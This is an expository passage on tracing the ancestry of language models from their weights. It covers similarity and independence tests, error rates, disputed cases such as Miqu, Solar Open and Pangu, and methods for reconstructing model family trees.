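Singular values and activations both recognised the models that had changed size, which the cosine missed, but both methods have weaknesses. The formula for the singular-value score gives 0.5 at a cut-off that Wang and colleagues chose from known examples, and the unrelated OPT-6.7B scored almost exactly that. Activations did worse when the researchers used Mistral 7B as the original. The unrelated Yi-1.5-6B scored 0.830, almost as high as the 0.850 of a real descendant expanded to 11 billion weights. Independent models can learn to treat the same questions as similar, and the scores also depend on which questions are used. Zhang and colleagues found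 a gap of about 0.8 between related and unrelated models with one set of questions, but only about 0.5 with another.

Activations can also reveal influence that didn't come through the weights. The developers of FuseLLM-7B trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the combined outputs of three models. Two of them, OpenLLaMA and MPT, contributed no weights, yet their activations scored 0.67 and 0.62 against FuseLLM's. Zhang and colleagues count these scores as successes because they aimed to find every model that had contributed, but the scores would mislead someone trying to establish where the weights came from.

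*AWM* (2025) reports the best results on models that have had very long further training. The method matches up the layers of the two models, then applies CKA to their attention weights, and takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics processor. It was tested on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related models had been through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, pruning, conversion to a mixture of experts, the addition of image input, or up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but with only 90 unrelated pairs, a method that wrongly flags 3% of unrelated pairs could still have made no errors.

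Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, argue that such tests are too narrow. They studied more than 110 pairs of models, which either had separate origins, came from one series but differed in size (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), or were made from the same base. AWM, HuRef and the standard-deviation curves all gave high scores to pairs with the same base. But AWM did worse than chance at distinguishing pairs from one series from pairs with separate origins, and the two groups' scores overlapped noticeably with the standard-deviation curves.

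Chen and colleagues separated these groups better with their own curve. For each table, they took the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Because weights average close to zero, this is nearly the standard deviation times a constant, so the result closely resembles Yoon and colleagues' curve. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues' curve also covers the feed-forward tables, which process each token separately after the attention step. These tables probably account for much of the improvement.

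Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. Unless a developer pruned one from the other, two models of different sizes share no weights, so a test of ancestry should give them a low score, as AWM did. A measure that gives them a high score is detecting a shared design and training recipe. Chen and colleagues' second measure, which compares the directions in which the tables stretch their inputs, is more useful for ancestry. It can distinguish derivatives of one base by the amount of data and kind of training used, which gives some information about what changed between parent and child.

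Several weak signals can also be more reliable together. Bin Adil and Aamir's program combines the cosine, standard deviations, singular values and a comparison of smaller scaling tables into one probability. It ranked the true parent first for all 13 published models tested. The highest probability it gave any of 107 wrong pairings was 0.66, below its threshold of 0.9. The program was less reliable at identifying how a model had been modified. It labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune, as a quantized copy. The fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the cosine was still 0.9998.

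### Traces of the random start

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of a model's random starting values. Because of these values, a model favours some tokens over others even before training. These preferences depend on the random seed, and training doesn't entirely erase them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) explains how to look for them when the untrained model is no longer available. The investigator averages each model's outputs over many inputs, picks out the outputs it favours most, and tests statistically whether the two models' preferences agree.

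The approach could help identify copiers who take a model early in its training and do most of the remaining training themselves. Tong and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly tested models after fine-tuning, when ancestry is much easier to detect, and warn that this may give a false sense of safety. They report that the traces survive prolonged training, changes of subject matter and modifications to the weights.

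### A test with a known error rate

A similarity score doesn't give the probability that two unrelated models would match that closely by chance. To decide whether two models are related, someone has to choose a threshold, usually by looking at models whose ancestry is known, and the next pair may be unlike any of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that doesn't need such a threshold.

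A test for shared ancestry starts with the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are when the models started from separate random values. This can hold even if developers trained both models on the same data, or trained one on the other's outputs. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as close a match if the null hypothesis is true. A very small p-value is strong evidence that the models are related.

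To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues need to know how well independent versions of a model would match the suspect. Training hundreds of new models would cost too much, so they make substitutes by shuffling the model's hidden units. Each unit keeps all its incoming and outgoing weights, so the shuffled model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

A shuffled copy is a fair substitute because training was just as likely to produce it as the original. The random starting values don't favour any position, so every order of the units is equally likely at the start. The usual training algorithms also apply the same rule to every unit, so reordering the starting values would have produced the same model with its units in the new order. The argument fails if a developer trains units differently according to their position. It also has to be extended to cover dropout, which switches off random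 units during training, but developers of language models rarely use dropout now.

Next, the researchers measure how closely the original matches the suspect, and do the same for each shuffled copy. If the suspect is independent, the original has no reason to match it better than the copies do, and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the suspect descends from the original, its units are still in roughly the original's order. The original then matches well and the shuffled copies don't. With T copies, the p-value is:

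p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

where k is the number of copies that match the suspect better than the original does, with ties broken at random. Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies. When they compared Llama 2 7B with the first LLaMA 7B, the p-value was 0.98, which means that 97 of the copies matched better than the original. When they compared it with Vicuna 7B v1.5, which LMSYS fine-tuned from Llama 2, none did. That gives (1 + 0) / 100, or 0.01, and no result from 99 copies can be lower.

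A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for a large search. If a website checked one model against 10,000 unrelated ones, about 100 of them would reach 0.01 by chance. With this method, a p-value of one in a billion would require about a billion shuffles.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by matching units instead of shuffling them. They calculate the cosine between every unit in a layer of one model and every unit in the same layer of the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In related models, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In independent models, the pairing amounts to a random shuffle. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

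r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. If every unit pairs with its own counterpart, each d is 0 and r is 1. Suppose a layer has four units, and the pairing swaps the first two with each other and the last two with each other. Each d is then 1 or −1, and r is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

Statisticians know how r varies when the order is random, so the test doesn't need shuffled copies. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of these units, and a random pairing would rarely give an r more than 0.02 from zero. An r of 0.1 would have a p-value below one in a trillion trillion. The researchers combine the p-values from all 32 layers with Fisher's method, a standard formula for pooling independent p-values. They can treat the layers as independent because the units in one can be shuffled without affecting another.

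The main trial used 21 models with the same design as LLaMA 7B, giving 69 related pairs and 141 unrelated ones. The test identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 7B and its descendants, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent, below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. One of these descendants, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, according to Zhu and colleagues, or 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

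Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. Llama 2's next-word predictions were closer to those of the unrelated LLaMA 7B than to those of its own descendant, Code Llama. Earlier researchers had also found the plain distance between two sets of weights unreliable. Zhu and colleagues got correct results from the same distance once they ranked it against the distances for shuffled copies, probably because this adjusts for how far apart the two models would be even without a shared ancestor.

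They also checked that similar training alone doesn't make models look related. They trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and its order. After 18 billion tokens, the matching test gave a p-value of 0.82. This was a short run by modern standards, but the 141 unrelated pairs in the main trial included many fully trained models.

A tiny p-value almost rules out coincidence, but it doesn't measure how much of one model remains in the other. It also doesn't show that anyone copied a finished model, because the test could find two models related if a company trained them separately from the same random initial weights. Other methods can give p-values too. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes MDIR, which works out how the two models' weights correspond and then calculates how likely such a correspondence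 would be by chance.

### The Miqu leak

Miqu appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024 as a set of quantized files named miqu-1-70b. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its own online service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which he said Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

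Zhu and colleagues later confirmed Miqu's link to Llama 2 from the weights. They compared Llama 2 70B with three other models of the same design. The p-value was below 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for Miqu. For Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, a finance model, it was 0.57 and 0.54, as expected for unrelated models.

The test would have given the same result if Llama 2 had descended from Miqu, or if both had come from some third model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell these cases apart, so the claim that Miqu descended from Llama 2 rests on Mensch's account. An outsider also couldn't have used the test to show that the files came from Mistral without one of Mistral's private models to compare them with.

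### Disguised models and reused layers

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rewrite its weights in ways that change many of the numbers but not the outputs. Unlike training a model away from its parent, this doesn't reduce performance. Wang and colleagues tried two such disguises on Llama 2 7B, and its cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.60 with one and 0.39 with the other. Their singular-value scores and the activation scores stayed as high as for undisguised copies. The first test by Zhu and colleagues also fails on disguised models, because it relies on the units being in their original order. They found further disguises that defeat the products of tables used in *HuRef*.

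A failed attempt to disguise a model's ancestry can leave evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that a model should attract suspicion if its weights look unrelated to another model's in a direct comparison but its singular values match closely.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for disguised models and for models with different designs. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units therefore has to reorder both sets in the same way. The test pairs up the units of the two models once using the first set and once using the second, then checks whether the two pairings agree. They should agree if the models are related, even if the units have been reordered, but only by chance if the models are independent, because each pairing is then essentially random.

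This test makes no assumptions about how the models were trained, but its result is no longer an exact p-value. In practice it still behaved like one, with results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and close to 0 for all 69 related pairs.

To imitate a determined copier, Zhu and colleagues replaced Vicuna's feed-forward layers one at a time with randomly initialised layers of twice the width, and trained each new layer to reproduce the old one's outputs. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2, presumably because a layer that has to work between unchanged layers ends up with similar units. This is encouraging, but nobody can list every way to disguise a copied model, and they don't claim that the test would withstand them all.

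The second test can also compare individual layers, which helps when a developer has reused only part of a model. Meta had said it made the two smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 layers with each of the 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, and counted a match when the result was below 0.0001. If the result behaves like a p-value, the chance of any false match across all 896 comparisons is less than one in ten. The matches showed which of the larger model's layers Meta had kept.

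Meta had reduced the number of hidden units in each feed-forward layer from 14,336 to 8,192. The pairings also showed that the units remaining in the first layer came from all over the original layer, not just from its first 8,192 units. Zhu and colleagues also compared Mistral 7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model of mixed design whose developers had reused some of Mistral's layers. This time they applied the matching test to individual weight tables. The two models appeared to share the table that turns tokens into numbers and some of the attention tables.

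## How similarity has been mistaken for copying

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI, publicly accused a rival, Upstage, of building its new model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two and found that some of their weights were 96.8% similar. Ko apologised two days later. Unrelated models score about as highly on the measure Ko had used.

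### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train Korean foundation models from scratch. The science ministry looked for random starting weights and a complete training record, according to KoreaTechDesk, and a model that reused anyone's trained weights would not qualify. The first evaluation was due to start on 5 January.

Ko had compared the two models' normalization weights. A language model repeatedly rescales the numbers passing through its layers to keep them in a manageable range, then multiplies each one by a learned normalization weight. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air both have 4,096 of these weights at each rescaling step, so Ko could calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists. The result was close to 1, as it would be for a fine-tune of GLM, so Ko concluded that Solar Open was one.

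Upstage answered the next day with a public session in Seoul. DigitalToday reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed the model's training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In the logs, the model's prediction error started high and fell gradually. A fine-tune of GLM would normally start with a much lower error, because GLM can already predict text. Checkpoints would be harder to fake than logs, which someone could invent fairly easily, because each set of weights has to develop plausibly into the next.

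Kim's other arguments were of mixed quality. One was that the two models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have little in common. Solar Open's tokenizer has about 196,000 tokens and GLM's has about 150,000. They share only about 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's, while Kim said that related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. The small overlap is good evidence that Upstage made its own tokenizer, but someone copying a model could replace the tokenizer and keep most of the weights.

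Kim also pointed out that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model, and said the other 99.9996% was completely different. But Ko hadn't compared those weights, so the percentage doesn't show how similar they are. Bin Adil and Aamir's program shows that a small sample can be enough to identify a parent if it comes from the right tables.

Ko had found similarities in the code and design too. Upstage said it had used open-source code from Hugging Face, which the licence lets anyone use, and had corrected the credit. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that Upstage deliberately kept the arrangement of the model's experts, or parallel sub-networks, close to that of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Solar Open sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that processes every token. Upstage could have taken these numbers from published descriptions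 without using anyone's weights.

On 3 January, Ko apologised for publishing the claim "without more rigorously verifying the basis", DigitalToday reported. Ko had gone public before finishing the checks because the country was already discussing the model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The science minister, Baek Kyung-hoon, praised the exchange as a sign that Korea's AI industry could correct itself.

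### Why unrelated weights can look almost identical

Normalization weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training. This is enough to produce a high cosine, as a simple example shows.

Suppose two unrelated models each have a list of 4,096 normalization weights. In both lists, the weights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly all of them lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If we multiply the weights in matching positions, the products average about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, because the lists have nothing to do with each other. The squares of the weights in each list average 0.5² + 0.1², or 0.26. The cosine is therefore:

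cosine = 0.25 / √(0.26 × 0.26) ≈ 0.96

Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean from its weights. What remains is the pattern of which weights are higher or lower than usual. In unrelated lists, the products of these differences cancel:

correlation = (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0

The cosine rises only from 0.96 for unrelated lists to 1 for identical ones, while the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Even if one list were high exactly where the other was low, the cosine would be about 0.92. The large weight tables don't have this problem because their weights average close to zero, so subtracting the average changes almost nothing.

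Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published the corrected calculation in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The cosine similarity between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air reaches 0.99 in the most similar layer, but the average correlation is about 0.01. For two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers, chance alone typically produces a correlation about 0.016 away from zero.

Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Solar Open were a fine-tune, its tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer much more than GLM's thirtieth. But position made almost no difference. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for the rest, and the average correlations were 0.013 and 0.011.

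For comparison, Sionic AI tested INTELLECT-3, which the company Prime Intellect made by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air. Its correlation with GLM was about 1.0. Sionic AI then checked whether Prime Intellect had frozen the normalization weights during training, which would have made this result meaningless. More than 90% of the weights had changed in each of the first three layers, though only slightly, and fewer than 10% had changed in most later layers.

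The other comparison was with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. Phi's correlation with both Solar Open and GLM was about 0.02, but its cosine with each reached about 0.99. By Ko's original measure, Phi looked as much like a copy of GLM as Solar Open did. Testing one unrelated model before publishing would have revealed the mistake.

Sionic AI warned that normalization weights are too small a part of a model to show whether Solar Open was independent, and recommended the methods in *HuRef* and *REEF*, which use the larger weight tables and the models' activations. That caution is reasonable because a copier can easily alter normalization weights, which is why Yoon and colleagues left them out of their method. A correlation near zero is still strong evidence against an ordinary fine-tune like INTELLECT-3, and the training records make Upstage's case considerably stronger.

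### Naver and Llama3-V

Another team in the Korean project had reused Chinese weights. Days after Ko's apology, developers compared the vision encoders of Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think and Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images and video into numbers the language model can process. The two encoders had a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a correlation above 98.9%, according to Korea Times' *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* (2026). A shared mean can't explain that correlation, because calculating a correlation subtracts the mean.

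Naver Cloud acknowledged using an outside encoder. It argued that the encoder should be considered separately from the parts it had developed itself, as Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reported. This distinction also matters for tracing, because a match in the vision encoder is not evidence about the language model attached to it. Later that month, the government dropped Naver Cloud and another team, NC AI, from the project but kept Upstage. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* linked Naver's removal to the dispute over training from scratch.

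An earlier accusation also proved correct. In June 2024, Llama3-V, a model from a Stanford group, turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model that accepts images and text. Both names refer to Meta's Llama 3, which anyone could download. If two teams build on the same public model, their weights will match even if neither copied the other, so an accuser has to find a match in something the public model didn't contain.

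### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known unresolved case began on 4 July 2025, when a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of making Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had said that it trained the model from scratch, but they suggest that the company expanded Qwen into a mixture of experts and then trained it further.

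Their evidence was the standard-deviation curves for the four attention tables in each layer. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973. The average was 0.927, against 0.3 to 0.7 for most pairs among the 12 models they compared. The curves for the feed-forward tables also looked very similar.

Correlation removes the mean, which avoids the mistake Ko would make six months later, but it can still mislead when the numbers follow a trend. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98 because both keep rising. If the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall from the first layer to the last in many models, their curves will be correlated without any copying. The background correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests that this is common. A correlation of 0.5 is ordinary for these curves, although it would be practically impossible between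 two lists of 4,096 unrelated normalization weights.

The score of 0.927 still stands out from that background and deserved an explanation, but it is much less clear how unlikely such a score would be by chance. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and some pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family reached 0.9. Yoon and colleagues would have needed thousands of unrelated pairs to show, for instance, that unrelated models score above 0.9 less than once in a thousand pairs.

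Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked the copyright in its code, according to Zhang's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025). The notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code. But open-source licences commonly require users to keep such notices, and a company can use another's code without using its weights.

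The two models have different vocabularies, which is compatible with either copying or independent development. HonestAGI suggested in *LLM Fingerprint*, its online page for the analysis, that Huawei had changed the vocabulary to hide the copying. That is possible, but if HonestAGI would also have treated a matching vocabulary as evidence of copying, it would have reached the same conclusion whatever it found. Upstage offered its different tokenizer as evidence of independence, but a copied model can also be given a new tokenizer.

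The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* noted that the original page soon disappeared from GitHub but an archived copy survived. Press reports called the accusers anonymous, although the paper lists six names. Alibaba had not commented when Zhang's article appeared on 7 July.

Anyone with enough storage could have repeated the calculation, since Huawei had released Pangu's weights on 30 June and Qwen's were already public, although Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to. The two sides hadn't agreed on a test with a known error rate. Zhu and colleagues had developed one that can compare models of different designs, and applying it to the feed-forward layers would have given much better evidence than the curves did. Huawei could also have shown its early checkpoints, as Upstage later did with its own. Without either kind of evidence, the correlation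 is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen.

### Checking one model against many

In these disputes, the accusers named a particular parent. A platform looking for undeclared parents has to compare each new model with many candidates, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false match.

Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, has a reference collection of 37 base models. Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, and someone uses it to compare a new model with 37 bases, none of which is its parent. The chance that a single comparison correctly finds no match is 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

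1 − 0.99³⁷ ≈ 0.31

A test that is right 99% of the time on unrelated pairs would still wrongly assign a parent to an independent model almost a third of the time when comparing it with all 37 bases. The figure would be somewhat lower if the errors tend to occur together, for instance because several bases resemble one another.

The share of matches that are correct also depends on how common copying is, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose the publishers of 10,000 models all say they trained them from scratch, but 100 are derivatives of the 37 bases, and the test flags all of them. About 3,070 of the other 9,900 would also match at least one base, so only about 3% of the flagged models would be derivatives. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were derivatives, about 76% of the models flagged by the same test would be derivatives.

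The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each comparison. The investigator divides 0.01 by the 37 comparisons and accepts only matches with a p-value below about 0.00027, which keeps the overall chance of a false match at about 1%. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test could reach that level with 3,699 shuffled copies instead of 99, and their faster matching test produces far smaller p-values for real derivatives. An ordinary similarity score doesn't come with a p-value, so someone would have to measure how often unrelated pairs exceed a given score, and measuring a rate of 0.00027 takes many thousands of pairs.

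Investigators can also search through many comparisons without meaning to. They can choose among several kinds of weight table, dozens of layers and at least half a dozen measures of similarity. If they try many combinations and publish the most striking one, they will sometimes find an impressive match between unrelated models. They can avoid this by choosing the measure and threshold before looking at the suspect model, or by reporting every comparison.

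### How modelDNA handles uncertain matches

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA with such disputes in mind. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent, so the program often leaves the parent unnamed.

The program combines its four measures of similarity, x₁ to x₄, into a probability with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the b's to pairs of models they had generated themselves, some related and some not. They required b₁ to b₄ to be zero or more, so that greater similarity can never lower the probability. One of the four measures is a cosine that includes normalization weights, much like the one that misled Ko. It does less harm here because the fitting includes unrelated pairs. If unrelated pairs score nearly as high as related ones, the measure barely separates the two groups and should have little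 influence on the result.

If the program can't calculate one of the measures, perhaps because the tables have different shapes, it uses the average value from unrelated pairs instead. This makes it more likely to miss a parent than to report a false one.

The program reports a match only when the probability is at least 0.9. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it describes the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. It declares a tie when two bases from the same family both pass 0.9 and are within 0.03 of each other. This can happen with a fine-tune of Mistral 7B, because versions 0.1 and 0.3 are closely related. Each report shows the usual scores of unrelated pairs next to the model's own, and describes a match as "statistically consistent with derivation". If a publisher hasn't named a parent, the program doesn't count that as a false claim.

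To test the program, Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 published models from six families. They identified the true parents from the developers' documentation rather than the Hugging Face labels, which the program is meant to check. They compared each model with eight possible parents and scored 13 models, leaving out two that they expected the program to have trouble with. All 13 true parents passed the threshold. The lowest score, 0.943, was for gemma-2b-it, the chat version of Google's Gemma 2B. None of the 107 unrelated pairings passed.

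Those are good results for a small test, but they don't show that the false positive rate is low enough for searching. If the program wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 107 of them. At that rate, checking an independent model against all 37 bases would produce a false match about 65% of the time. The real rate is probably much lower, since every unrelated pair scored well below the threshold, but the test is too small to show how much lower. The 107 pairings also reuse the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 107 separate pairs would. Similarly, a program that misses a fifth of true parents could still have found all 13.

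Bin Adil and Aamir also left some harder comparisons out of the test. They did not count wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral 7B version 0.3 for a model made from version 0.1, because they reasoned that such models are related. But someone enforcing a licence may need to know which version a developer used, and the test provides little evidence of how well the program can identify it.

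The program did not match either of the two models they left out to its parent. One was a quantized copy in a format the program can't fully read, and the program ranked the true parent first without calling it a match. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier 48-layer model that Upstage had made from a 32-layer one. The program reported "no match" and noted the different number of layers. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as abstaining, but a reader could easily take "no match" to mean that the model was independent. The program would probably have given the same answer in the Solar Open dispute, because Solar Open has 48 layers and GLM-4.5-Air has 46.

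Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that the program's rankings are more reliable than its exact probabilities. They fitted the formula to artificial models, and 13 real derivatives are too few to check whether matches given a probability of 0.95 are correct 95% of the time. The probabilities will also be too high if related pairs are much rarer among the models being searched than among those used to fit the formula.

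## Reconstructing family trees and the ingredients of merged models

A platform that finds 20 related models may want to know which came from which. Comparing them two at a time gives 190 similarity scores, but parentage can't be read from any of the scores. To build a family tree, the platform has to choose which pairs to link and work out which model in each linked pair is the parent. Merged models make this harder because their parents may have contributed different shares.

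### Why similarity can't identify the parent

The distance between two models' weights is the same whichever model came first. Suppose three models have only two weights each: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 0) and C is (0, 1). A and C are each 1 away from B and about 1.41 away from each other, so linking the closest models gives A–B and B–C. But three histories fit these distances equally well. A and C could both be fine-tunes of B, A could have been fine-tuned into B and B into C, or C could have been fine-tuned into B and B into A.

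The direction of each link has to come from other evidence, such as an upload date or a property of the weights that changes steadily during training. For a whole tree, knowing the original base model is enough, because every link then points away from it.

*Neural Lineage* (2024) describes a method that avoids the problem by starting with a known child model and choosing its parent from a list of candidates. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) points out that this method needs the fine-tuning data, which someone hiding a model's origin is unlikely to share.

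### Building a tree from weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* introduces MoTHer, a method that reconstructs family trees from model weights alone. It links models based on the distance between them and infers the direction of each link from the shape of their weight distributions.

For ordinary fine-tunes, the distance is the straight-line distance between two models' weights, averaged over the layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between each pair. For LoRA fine-tunes, MoTHer subtracts one model's tables from the other's and counts the singular values that aren't close to zero. A LoRA correction with 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A has at most 8 such values. The difference between two siblings that each have such a correction can have up to 16, so by this count they are further from each other than from their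 parent.

To find the direction, MoTHer calculates the kurtosis of each layer's weights, w, whose mean is μ, and adds up the results:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with more extreme values has a higher one. The researchers found that kurtosis almost always rose while a model trained on large, general datasets and fell while it specialised in one task. They suggest that general data requires a wider variety of weights. Among fine-tunes, the model with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. The rule reverses for further general training, so the user has to know which kind of training each model had.

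MoTHer combines the two measures into a cost for making model i the parent of model j:

Mᵢⱼ = Dᵢⱼ + λ(Kᵢⱼ ⊕ Tᵢⱼ)

D is the distance. K is 1 if i has a lower kurtosis than j, and T is 1 for general training. K ⊕ T is 1 if K and T differ and 0 if they match, so a link that points the wrong way according to kurtosis gets an added penalty of λ. The researchers set λ to 0.3 times the average distance.

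Suppose the three models above are all specialised fine-tunes, B has the highest kurtosis, and λ is 0.3. If B is the parent of both A and C, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If A is the parent of B and B is the parent of C, the total is 2.3, because the link from A to B points towards higher kurtosis and so adds λ. MoTHer would therefore make B the root.

With more models, there are too many possible trees to check individually. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the minimum directed spanning tree, the one whose links have the lowest total score. It first gives each model the parent with the lowest score. If some of these links form a loop, it breaks the loop where doing so adds least to the total. Because the algorithm would also join unrelated models, MoTHer first sorts the models into families by distance. In the tests, the researchers supplied the number of families.

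The main test used four collections, each with 105 image classifiers descended from or including five unrelated base models. Each base had four children and 16 grandchildren. MoTHer had to get both the link and its direction right. It scored 100% on LoRA fine-tunes with corrections of different sizes, 96% when the corrections were all the same size, and 94% on full fine-tunes. In the collection that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning, it scored 90% on each tree, although the paper's results table gives 83% for the whole collection. Random guessing would score about 5%.

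MoTHer also recovered three of the four links among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It misidentified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two were siblings. On a deeper tree of 121 models across five levels, its accuracy was 79%.

### Harder collections and real repositories

The researchers had created nearly all of these test models themselves, mostly by fine-tuning on different tasks. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) tried MoTHer on image classifiers that all learned the same task and differed less in how they were trained. Each test had 10 base models with 12 descendants each, so there were 120 correct links to find.

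MoTHer's F1 score was 0.817, or about 98 correct links, when the descendants were successive checkpoints from one training run. The score fell to 0.092, or about 11 links, when they differed in random seed, and was slightly lower when they differed in learning rate or final-layer design. It was zero when they differed in the algorithm used to adjust the weights.

The plain accuracy, nearly 99% in every test, is misleading because it counts every possible link among 130 models. Almost all of those links are absent, so a program that found no links would score over 99%.

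Part of the difficulty may come from how Falk and colleagues set up the tests. They had fewer than 12 variations of some settings, so they made up the rest with checkpoints from different stages of the same runs. Neighbouring checkpoints can easily be closer to each other than to the base model. Public repositories contain many such near-duplicates, though, so a useful method has to handle them.

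Horwitz and colleagues designed a method for real repositories, as part of their proposed atlas of all models. For most links, it uses upload dates to decide which model is the parent. These dates can be misleading in a dispute between two companies, but they are usually right across a whole site. The parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented links on Hugging Face. The figure may be lower for links that people have hidden.

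The program goes through the models from oldest to newest and looks for each one's parent among similar earlier models. It never uses an exact duplicate or a quantized copy as a parent, because 99.41% of quantized models on the site had no recorded children. If the models closest in weights are also closest in time, it treats them as checkpoints from one run and links each to the nearest earlier one. Otherwise it treats them as siblings and chooses the oldest as the parent. For merges, it uses any parents listed on the model card, so the result can be a network instead of a tree.

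The table shows the percentage of models whose parents each method identified correctly in three families.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parent for every model | 15.0 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| MoTHer | 32.8 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| Horwitz and colleagues | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.1 |

Much of the improvement came from simple rules based on how people use the site. Without the rule about quantized copies, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%, because a quantized copy is almost as close to the original's children as the original is. The researchers treated declared parents as correct, after filling some gaps by hand. They also removed many childless models to limit downloads, so the results may not carry over exactly to complete families.

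Both methods need models of the same shape. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes a distance that also works between models with different sizes and tokenizers. The method converts each layer into a table of relationships between tokens that all the models share, then measures the angle between two models' sets of tables. The distance is 0 between two copies of a model and close to 1.57, a right angle in radians, between unrelated models. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each with one another would take about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting the downloads.

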